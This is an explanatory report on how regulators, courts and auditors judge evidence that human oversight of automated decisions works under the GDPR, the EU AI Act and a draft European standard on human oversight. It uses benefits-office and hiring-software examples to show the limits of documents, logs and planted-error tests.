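# What regulators and auditors accept as evidence that human oversight of automated decisions works

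## What has to be shown, and the three kinds of evidence

In the law on automated decisions, human oversight means that people monitor an automated system and can disregard, correct or stop it. Legislators in the European Union and elsewhere require it where software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or a treatment. The requirement is hard to enforce because a caseworker who checks every recommendation carefully can leave the same record as one who clicks "approve" all day, since both put their names to the decisions. Regulators and auditors have not settled on a way to tell the two apart.

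Suppose a city benefits office receives 1,000 applications for housing support each month. Software reads every application and recommends granting or refusing it. A caseworker sees the recommendation on a screen, with the applicant's file available, and either approves or changes it. An inspector asks the manager what evidence she has that caseworkers really check the software's recommendations.

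### Documents, records and tests

Documentary evidence, which sets out how the office intends oversight to work, is the easiest kind to hand over. The manager has a policy requiring caseworkers to review every recommendation, a role description giving them the power to change recommendations, and a certificate for everyone who attended the half-day training course. She also has an impact assessment, a structured account of a system's risks and the safeguards against them, usually written before the system is first used.

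Documents are more useful as evidence than their reputation suggests. If no document gives caseworkers the power to change a recommendation, they may well lack it, and the inspector has found a serious problem early. Documents also record what the office promised, so that someone can later compare this with what it does. But a training certificate proves only that a caseworker attended, not that she would notice when the software has taken a monthly income for a weekly one, or what she does on a Friday afternoon with sixty files to clear.

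For that, the inspector would turn to the office's operating records, such as logs and case files. They can show who opened which file, for how long, whether the caseworker changed the recommendation and what reason she entered. Some patterns are almost enough on their own to show that oversight is failing. If caseworkers approve most refusals within five seconds and never open the attachments, they have not read them. People tend to look first at the share of recommendations that caseworkers change, but that figure is much harder to interpret than it looks.

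Suppose the caseworkers change 20 of the 1,000 recommendations in a month, or 2%. Offices with very different results could report that same rate. In one, the software made 20 errors and the caseworkers corrected them all. In another, it made 100 errors and they corrected 20, so applicants received 80 wrong decisions. In a third, it also made 100 errors, but the caseworkers picked the 20 recommendations to change more or less at random. They corrected 2 of the wrong ones and spoiled 18 of the 900 right ones, so applicants received 116 wrong decisions, 16 more than the software would have produced alone.

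In symbols, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that caseworkers correct, and *f* the share of right ones that they change by mistake. The change rate *c* is then

*c* = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

and the log supplies only *c*. An independent estimate of *e* helps a good deal, because *h* cannot be larger than *c* divided by *e*. If a separate check of the software finds errors in 10% of its recommendations, a change rate of 2% means that the caseworkers catch a fifth of them at the very most.

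The Dutch Data Protection Authority is similarly cautious about the figure. Its consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes counting how often reviewers reject an output as a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. (The final guidance followed on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.) The draft also cites a case from Poland that offers another explanation for a low rate. A handbook warned staff at public employment offices that the system recorded every change, and they rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. Some of them may have noticed errors and let them pass, but a log of approvals would look the same if they had missed those errors.

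Performance evidence consists of results from cases where somebody already knows the right answer. The inspector could slip files with deliberate errors into the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch, a method the Dutch Data Protection Authority compares to mystery shopping. Or experienced colleagues could decide a random sample of files afresh, without seeing the recommendation, and the office could compare their answers with the original decisions. Either method estimates *h* directly, which the papers and the change rate cannot do.

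Tests have weaknesses too. Planted errors may be cruder than real ones, and staff who know they are being tested pay more attention. Small tests are also imprecise. If a team catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. For some questions, such as whether an applicant is too ill to work, even experts disagree about the right answer. Caseworkers might also spot every planted error but lack the power to change a real decision without a supervisor's signature, which is hard to get in practice.

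### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Discussions of failed oversight often confuse automation bias with rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, people accept the output as true too quickly and may ignore what they know or can see for themselves. Rubber-stamping is the act of approving an output without assessing it, and either problem can occur without the other.

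A benefits caseworker who sees the software's recommendation to refuse a claim before she opens the file may read an ambiguous payslip as supporting refusal, even if she spends twenty minutes on the file and reads every page. Her log entry will still look exemplary. A colleague may think the software is poor but approve its recommendations unread because the office expects eighty decisions a day.

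The two problems call for different evidence. Operating records are reasonably good at exposing the second caseworker's problem, since they can show fast decisions and unopened files. They are poor at exposing automation bias, which requires comparing what reviewers decide with and without the recommendation. Under the Dutch draft, an organisation can ask reviewers to decide several cases before the algorithm gives its input, and then compare the two sets of answers. The remedies also differ, since a course on automation bias might help the first caseworker but would do very little for the second, who needs fewer files.

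People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a system that is more accurate than they are, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority calls algorithmic aversion. A high change rate therefore doesn't prove good oversight either.

### Two legal questions

The manager has to show different things under data protection law and product law, so evidence that satisfies an inspector under one may be irrelevant under the other.

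The data protection question comes from Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a housing benefit plainly has such an effect. The leading interpretation is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) from the Article 29 Working Party, the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board. The Working Party read the article as a general prohibition that protects people whether or not they invoke it. An organisation may take solely automated decisions of this weight only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases,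 the person can still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

If a caseworker really takes part in the decision, the prohibition does not apply and the office needs none of the exceptions. That gives organisations a motive to describe their staff as more involved than they are. The Article 29 Working Party foresaw this and said that a controller (the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed) cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". In its example, a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, and the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must carry it out, and that person should consider all the relevant data. Lawyers and regulators now usually call this test meaningful human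 involvement.

These criteria need different kinds of evidence. A role description can partly prove authority. A certificate is weak proof of competence, and a test is much stronger. Policies cannot show whether a person had actual influence or looked at all the relevant data, because those are questions about conduct. Yet the only record that the Article 29 Working Party specifically recommends here is documentary. Controllers should identify and record, as part of their data protection impact assessment, the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it takes place. The guidelines set no rate at which reviewers should change decisions and no test of accuracy. On the wording of the guidelines, a caseworker who has the authority, knows the rules and weighs the whole file has taken part in the decision even if they get it wrong, and Article 22 is satisfied. Competence is the only criterion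 for which performance evidence could be relevant.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft circulated in the Council of the EU early in 2026 appeared to drop that change. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing text still applies. The United Kingdom has already replaced the article with a test of "no meaningful human involvement" (*Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

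Product law covers the system rather than the decision. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, obliges developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The software in the benefits office could meet this requirement with a clear screen, an explanation for each recommendation and an obvious button for changing it. But if the office allows its caseworkers only thirty seconds per file, the decisions may still count as solely automated under the GDPR. Conversely, patient and experienced staff can make up for a badly designed screen.

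### Who has to prove it

Article 5(2) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), known as the accountability principle, makes the controller (the organisation that uses the data) responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". Greece's data protection authority, in *The accountability principle*, describes this as having to prove compliance at any time. The benefits office therefore has to collect its evidence as it goes along, because it cannot recreate last year's logs when a complaint arrives.

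The most useful judgment on what such proof involves is about computer security. In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that attackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's systems and put personal data online, in an attack that affected more than 6 million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510. The agency produced documents to prove that it had taken all necessary measures, and the first court dismissed her claim, in part because she had not proved that the agency had failed to act. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), that court placed the burden of proof on the agency, because the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what went on inside the controller's systems.

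The Court of Justice of the EU also said that a national court must examine the content of the measures, how the controller applied them and their practical effects, not only how the controller intended to meet its obligations. In the benefits office, an inspector taking this approach would check the policy, then the logs, then some measure of whether the caseworkers catch errors. The judges also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, and that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor sufficient on its own. By the same reasoning, neither one wrong refusal nor a consultant's favourable opinion would be enough to establish whether oversight works.

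The analogy holds fairly well for the burden of proof. Article 24 of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that all their processing complies with the regulation, including Article 22, and recital 74 extends this to "the effectiveness of the measures". The analogy is weaker for the demand for practical effects. The court derived that demand from Article 32, which concerns security and expressly lists regular testing of effectiveness among the measures a controller may need. Article 22 has no such provision. An authority that wanted performance evidence of human oversight could use this judgment, but it would have to argue that the court's reasoning extends to Article 22.

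### Who asks, and when

The evidence available depends heavily on when someone asks for it. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The benefits office is a deployer. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, before a product goes on sale, that it meets the legal requirements. The provider can do this alone for some products, but others need a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the purpose.

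| Who asks | When | What evidence can exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, checking its own product | Before sale | Design documents, instructions, tests with trial users |
| A notified body | Before sale, and in some fields at later audits | The provider's technical file and test results |
| A data protection authority | Often after a complaint | The deployer's policies and training records, and logs if it kept any |
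| A court | After a dispute has arisen | Whatever the parties submit or the court orders them to produce |
| A public auditor | After months or years of use | Documents, logs and outcomes across many cases |

Someone can run a test with planted errors at almost any of these points, but operating records exist only after real use, and only if somebody decided in advance what the system should log. If the software in the benefits office stores the final decision but not the original recommendation, nobody can work out how often caseworkers changed the recommendation. A complaint usually concerns one refusal. A single file can show that a caseworker ignored a payslip but not whether she does so routinely, so the authority has to widen its inquiry before it can say anything about the office.

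The provider has the opposite problem, because before the first sale it has no complaints or case files. It also has to make its argument about caseworkers it does not employ and whose working day it does not control.

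## The EU AI Act: how conformity assessment checks human oversight

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Human oversight, under Article 14, is one of the requirements the provider has to meet. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices and machines. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits.

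Providers do not have to carry out these conformity assessments yet. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) gives the original starting dates as 2 August 2026 for most of the rules and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 EU legislators moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing conformity (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Until the new dates, nobody has to decide whether a system satisfies Article 14, so the evidence on the procedure consists of legal texts and commentary.

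### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14(1) requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively for the whole time they are in use (European Commission consolidated text, 27 July 2026). Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, software that ranks job applicants might mark down women who have taken career breaks, and a recruiter might misuse it by inviting the top ten names without opening a CV. Such misuse is easy to foresee, so the provider cannot design only for diligent users.

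Paragraph 3 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider of hiring software could hide the ranking until the recruiter has noted a first opinion of the applicant, or it could tell employers to have a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the Act sets no minimum share that the provider must build in. If the provider leaves most of the oversight to the employer, its file will describe measures that nobody has yet carried out.

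Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do. The table applies them to hiring software. Its examples and tests are illustrations and do not come from the Act.

| Ability | Example in hiring | How a provider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | A recruiter notices that every CV with two columns gets a low score | Introduce a fault and see who reports it |
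| Remain aware of automation bias | She reads a low-ranked CV as carefully as a high-ranked one | Compare decisions made with and without the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 70 is not a 70% chance of doing the job well | Ask recruiters what particular scores mean |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She invites the applicant whom the software ranked last | Try it on the screen, then check that the change takes effect |
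| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The head of recruitment halts the ranking and no application is lost | Press the button |

An examiner can check the override and stop functions by using the software. To find out whether recruiters understand the software, read its scores correctly and stay alert to their own over-reliance, the provider has to test it with recruiters. The Act requires the provider to enable each of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

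Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a railway station. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where the technology matters most, if legislators consider it disproportionate.

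For these systems, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified each result, so here the Act does prescribe an operating record of who carried out the oversight. Recital 73 suggests that automatically recording both confirmations could be enough. But two names in a log do not show that the officers judged independently. Two officers who each miss 10% of false matches will both miss only 1% if they judge independently, but 10% if the second simply agrees with the first.

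### The technical file and who examines it

The provider records its case in a technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Two passages directly concern human oversight. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Point 3 requires detailed information about those measures and about the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes. A provider could satisfy both passages in writing without testing the oversight in practice.

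Under point 2(g), which is more demanding, the provider must describe its testing procedures and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. It must also include test logs and dated, signed test reports. Human oversight, under Article 14, is one of those other requirements, so on a natural reading the file needs some measurement of it.

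Technical documentation will be shorter for many providers. The final text of the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, use a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. Hiring software often comes from companies of this size, so including a field for test results on the form might improve the evidence on human oversight more than the wording of Annex IV does.

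Who reads the file depends on the system. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the routes in detail, and the table gives a simplified version.

| System | Procedure | Who examines the file before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, benefits and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control under Annex VI | The provider |
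| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in products such as machinery, lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the law on that product, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

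Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system (the company's rules for designing, testing and monitoring its products) complies with Article 17 of the Act. It also examines its technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the AI system after sale match the file. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to see any of this before the first sale.

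According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, and it may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can access the training and test data where relevant and, as a last resort, the trained model. It must refuse a certificate if the system does not conform. After certification, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

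These powers cover every requirement for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A notified body could ask the maker of a face recognition system how many false matches trained operators reject, and run its own trial if the answer was unsatisfactory. But only biometric systems go through the full Annex VII procedure, and even their providers can avoid it by following harmonised standards. That option depends on standards that do not all exist yet, and the one on human oversight is still a draft.

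### One hiring system and its file

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant and recommends whom to interview. An employer's recruiter sees the ranked list and makes the decision. Annex III lists recruitment, so the software is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions, and the provider judges this itself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that a provider can argue that its system merely supports a human decision, although automation bias may lead that human to follow it anyway. If the argument succeeds, Article 14 does not apply. The hiring company would probably fail, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people and scoring applicants on their CVs is hard to describe as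 anything but profiling, but the loophole does exist in other fields.

The company then builds the software, assembles its file and carries out the internal control assessment under Annex VI. The file would contain roughly the following on human oversight.

| Item, with its place in Annex IV | Likely content | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User interface and instructions for use (point 1) | Pictures of the ranked list, steps for overriding it, a warning about over-reliance | Documentary |
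| Assessment of oversight measures (point 2(e)) | Reasons for showing the CV before the score, and for asking employers to reread some rejections | Documentary |
| Test logs and signed reports (point 2(g)) | Error rates of the software and, if the company ran a trial, of recruiters using it | Performance |
| Capabilities and limits (point 3) | Accuracy for men and women, types of CV that the software misreads | Performance, but of the software alone |
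| Risk management (point 5) | Over-reliance as a risk, the measures against it and the risk that remains | Documentary |
| Standards applied, or the solutions used instead (point 7) | A list with explanations | Documentary |
| Plan for monitoring after sale (point 9) | How the company will collect change rates and complaints from employers | Documentary, though it may produce operating records later |

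Only the recruiter trial would show whether anybody catches the software's errors. In a simple version, the company could ask 40 experienced recruiters to judge the same 50 applications, 10 of which the software has ranked wrongly, and show the ranking to only half of the recruiters. Suppose the recruiters without the ranking judge 8 of those 10 applications correctly on average, and those with it only 5. Seeing the ranking would then have made recruiters more likely to repeat the software's errors.

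The company can then test its remedies on a different group of recruiters. If they still catch only 5 errors with the warning added, the warning has not helped. If they catch 7 when the ranking is hidden until they have recorded a first opinion, the company has a reason to choose that design and a result to put in the file.

A test of human oversight also has to count the right recommendations that recruiters overturn. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may push providers towards this kind of overcorrection, since automation bias is the only psychological bias it names. A provider could make the software express doubt about all its results. Suppose recruiters then catch 7 of the 10 wrong recommendations instead of 5, but overturn 6 of the 40 right ones instead of 2. Wrong decisions rise from 7 to 9. The provider's figures on automation bias improve, but the extra mistakes harm the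 employer and the applicants.

The trial also assumes that the company knows which rankings are wrong. That is easy to tell if the software has missed an applicant's degree, but much harder if the complaint is unfairness. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which the provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the best group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system recommends four men and three women for interview. The women's success rate of 30% is 75% of the men's 40%, so the result is unfair by the provider's rule. The employer might reasonably disagree, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

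The provider's rule also does not bind the recruiter. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, she would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, in which judges have relied more on context and judgement than on statistics. Her decision to let the selection stand might be automation bias or a defensible view of the law, and the provider's threshold cannot be used to tell which. Performance evidence is therefore much stronger for factual errors than for fairness. A provider could still test factual errors properly, and the difficulty of assessing fairness is a poor excuse for skipping that test.

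### What happens in the employer's office

Article 26 applies to the employer, as the deployer, once it starts using the software. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor how the system operates, tell the provider about problems and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using one to help decide about them. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, must also write an impact assessment under Article 27.

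The employer must also keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, so the log may lawfully be gone if an applicant complains after eight. The employer does not have to log anything that the software does not record. Article 26 does not require it to note why a recruiter overrode a recommendation, calculate a change rate or test whether she notices errors. The provider's decisions about logging therefore largely determine what an inspector can find, much as in the housing benefits office.

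An employer would naturally offer a training certificate as proof that its recruiters are competent. EU legislators weakened the Act's general training duty in 2026. Article 4 now requires organisations only to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, and expressly states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. But the list of amendments does not include Article 26, which therefore still requires the people who carry out oversight to be competent. An employer whose recruiters cannot interpret the scores should not be able to defend itself by citing Article 4.

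Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism concerns this division of labour between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Psychologists have linked it to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and accountability for the results, as well as to the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not how many applications a recruiter has to process in a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes, because the competence and training that Article 26 requires should be read together with Article 14. They present this as a plausible interpretation rather than settled law.

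The Act's existing text already offers a partial solution. A provider that finds in its trial that recruiters stop catching errors above 30 applications an hour can set that limit in the instructions, as a measure for the deployer under Article 14(3). The employer, which must follow the instructions, would then have to observe the limit, and an inspector could check compliance using the time stamps in the log. However, a provider that wants to sell software on the promise of faster hiring has little reason to set such a limit.

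For most Annex III systems, the market surveillance authority, which polices products already on the market, is the first outside body with the power to inspect the system's documentation. Under Article 74 and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, these authorities can demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and obtain product samples. Providers of high-risk systems must give them full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, where this is necessary for the authority's task. An authority can also obtain the source code, but only after testing and audits have proved insufficient. The Act extends the general powers to deployers, so an authority could also ask the employer for its logs and training records.

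None of these powers expressly covers a test of the employer's recruiters. An authority could test the software with its own applications, or have experts decide a sample of old cases again and compare their decisions with the original ones. It would probably need the employer's cooperation to slip applications with deliberate errors into the recruiters' daily work.

The 2026 amendments can split supervision of some hiring tools. If one company makes both the hiring software and the general-purpose AI model underneath it, the European Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the provider. The AI Office can also inspect and demand documents, but its exclusive responsibility covers the employer only if the employer belongs to the same group as the provider. One official might then examine the screen recruiters use while another examines their workload, although the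 two together may cause poor oversight.

### Whether the provider has to prove that oversight works

Critics often complain that EU legislators demanded effective oversight but will accept paperwork as proof. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, says the Act assumes that the design of AI systems will make human oversight effective. It gives self-driving cars that let their operators become distracted for long periods as a counterexample, and argues for testing human oversight in each high-risk application.

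The complaint is too sweeping as a reading of the law. Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, already requires providers to test high-risk systems to ensure that they comply with every requirement in the same section, including Article 14 on human oversight. Providers must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. Article 11 requires a technical file that demonstrates compliance, and legislators kept that wording when they amended the article in 2026. Together with the signed test reports in Annex IV, these provisions make a good case that a provider needs results as well as a description of its measures.

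Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion from the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as a duty to notify, and meet it with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that the requirement that oversight be effective has no meaning if nobody assesses whether the measures achieved their aim. They therefore reject the defence that a provider only has to "enable" awareness and does not promise that any recruiter will be aware.

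Annex IV applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and it refers to the metrics the provider used without naming any for oversight. A provider could therefore test that the override button works, record a pass and claim that it has tested human oversight. This seems to me insufficient under the text of the Act, because several of the abilities in Article 14(4) are human abilities, which no test of the software alone can measure.

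That reading would still let the provider choose the threshold. If recruiters in the trial catch 5 errors out of 10, nothing in the Act settles whether oversight is effective, and the provider can decide beforehand that 5 is enough. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A provider that assesses itself has an incentive to choose the checklist.

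Enforcement after the event is even harder. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision can rarely prove automation bias, because psychologists need many observations to establish it, and that re-enacting an employer's whole process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information recruiters received and check time stamps for signs of inattention. These experts would again be relying on documents and operating records, which are poor evidence of automation bias.

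These difficulties are much smaller for a provider before it sells the system. It can choose the applications, plant the errors and decide who sees the ranking, so it can obtain evidence at modest cost that a court would struggle to reconstruct. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", though they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will prescribe it for every high-risk system. As a fallback, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They also want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that providers must keep up with it.

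Jacobs and colleagues focus more on who does the checking. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses the competence of conformity assessment bodies, so one would expect them to favour outside assessment, although they write in their own names. They think an assessor needs to examine the organisation behind an AI system as well as the product, and to keep monitoring the system once it is in use. Annex VII largely meets both conditions. Annex VI provides for neither a third party nor continued surveillance of the quality management system, although it covers hiring, benefits and most of the other uses in Annex III.

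This argument is about AI systems in general, but it applies especially to human oversight. Recruiters who are careful in a trial may stop opening CVs after six months of mostly sensible recommendations. Article 72 requires the provider to collect data after sale and evaluate whether the system still complies, which includes looking for this decline. For hiring systems, no outsider routinely checks whether the provider has looked.

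The 2026 amendments address part of the criticism for AI in regulated products. Jacobs and colleagues feared that the Commission's proposal would add an assessment of the quality management system but remove the notified body's explicit power to test the AI system itself. The final text of Article 43(3), in the Future of Life Institute's copy, includes both the assessment and the power to test, along with periodic audits. But the Commission may limit requirements such as Article 14 for products whose own legislation protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits. Legislators did not extend outside assessment to hiring systems.

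More detailed rules on evidence may come from the European standards. According to VDE, a German technology association, the planned standard prEN 18285 will set out the types of evidence required for each of the Act's requirements and the phases of an assessment. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a *Human oversight guideline* that lists "forced error" as a topic. A hiring company that follows the European standards will have to run something like the recruiter trial if they require results from people using the system, but it can complete its file without a trial if they require only a description of the measures.

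## The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act lists what people must be able to do with a high-risk system, but not how a provider should achieve this or how an assessor should check it. EU product laws usually leave that detail to standards. Legislators set "essential requirements". *prEN 18286* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), a draft standard on quality management, defines these as the results to attain or the hazards to deal with, without the technical solutions. The European Commission then asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, to write down ways of meeting the requirements.

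### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Article 14 requires, for example, that people can stop the system in a safe state. A hiring company and an inspector could easily disagree about what "safe" means when the software has ranked only half the applicants. A standard could settle this in advance by requiring the software to keep every application, mark the ranking as incomplete and send no rejections. An assessor could then press the stop button and check whether the software does all three.

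Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that comply with the relevant clauses gain a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Authorities must then treat their systems as meeting the corresponding requirements of the Act unless they can show otherwise. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone does not start the presumption, and the presumption lapses if the EU removes the reference.

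The presumption of conformity covers only the articles of the Act that a table in the standard's Annex ZA matches to clauses. In the draft on quality management, CEN-CENELEC marked Article 17(2), on adapting the quality system to the provider's size, as "Not covered", so a company that followed every clause of that standard would still gain no presumption on that point.

The wording of the clauses on human oversight will therefore determine what counts as enough evidence in most cases. If a paragraph in the manual is enough to meet the standard's requirement on automation bias, a provider that includes one gets the presumption of conformity even if recruiters ignore the paragraph. An authority that doubted the system would then have to produce its own evidence.

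### How human oversight got its own part

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI originally covered human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency. *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a project record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes this combined Part 1 and lists a comment period ending on 12 November 2024. The document still covered all three subjects over a year later. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group reviewed the last requests for changes in January 2026 and sent its final version to the Commission.

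The drafters then split the standard into parts in stages. In ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a record of 11 March, Part 3 is titled "Transparency and human oversight". By late May, Part 3 covered only human oversight, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body. Part 1, which now covers only logging, went to public enquiry on 28 May, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists transparency as Part 2.

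The new numbering can mislead people who use older guidance. In December 2025, Spain's AESIA cited prEN 18229-1 as a technical reference for human oversight, but that number now refers to the draft on logging.

Part 3 came out for comment in summer 2026. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July. DIN published its version on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment in such an enquiry without belonging to the national standards body.

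The national bodies also vote on the draft. CEN weights their votes, requires them to justify a negative one and allows for a second enquiry. A bad result doesn't necessarily delay a standard for long. The enquiry on the quality management standard closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and ETUC reports that the draft had too little support, measured both by the number of members in favour and by the population they represent. Yet Portail Qualité listed the standard as published in July. At that pace Part 3 could be ready in spring 2027, well before the first high-risk duties start, though the EU would still have to cite it.

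For now, providers can use the draft for planning but can't rely on it for a presumption of conformity. The enquiry text of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), opens with a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

### What Part 3 covers

DIN publishes the table of contents of Part 3 and sells the full draft. The headings describe the subjects in some detail but do not show what a provider must do. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and only the full text shows which verb a clause uses. The headings also give no detection rates, time limits or sample sizes.

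The main chapter begins with risk management. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios and on the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to prevent harm. For hiring software, this might be the two days before the employer sends its rejections. For a machine that can crush a hand, it would be a fraction of a second. Another clause covers cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The chapter also has a clause on "Overload and conflict". If it deals with how many cases one person can handle, it would fill a gap in Article 14, which does not mention workload.

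The draft then divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. An employer might have a second recruiter reread some of the rejected applications every Friday, or the software might alert a recruiter when it cannot read a CV. Someone could also watch the scores on a dashboard as they come in. (These examples are illustrations, since the contents list gives none.)

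An assessor would have to test each measure differently. Suppose the software raises an alert for half of its errors, and recruiters correct 90% of those but none of the others. A test of the alerts alone would give a detection rate of 90%, although recruiters correct only 45% of all errors. The assessor therefore needs to know about errors that caused no alert, which the log will not identify. For continuous monitoring, the problem is that someone who watches a dashboard attentively in a twenty-minute trial may not do so for a whole shift.

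Clause 5.4 covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. One of its headings is "Limitations on residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after the provider has taken its own measures. The heading could mean a firm limit, which the Act does not set, or something much weaker, such as a duty to document the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

The draft standard has separate clauses for the functions that disregard, override and reverse an output. In ordinary language, a recruiter disregards a score by ignoring it, overrides it by entering her own, and reverses it by undoing something that has already happened. Disregarding and overriding are easy to test on the software itself. Reversal may depend on the employer's other systems, because the hiring software can restore an applicant to the list but cannot recall the rejection email.

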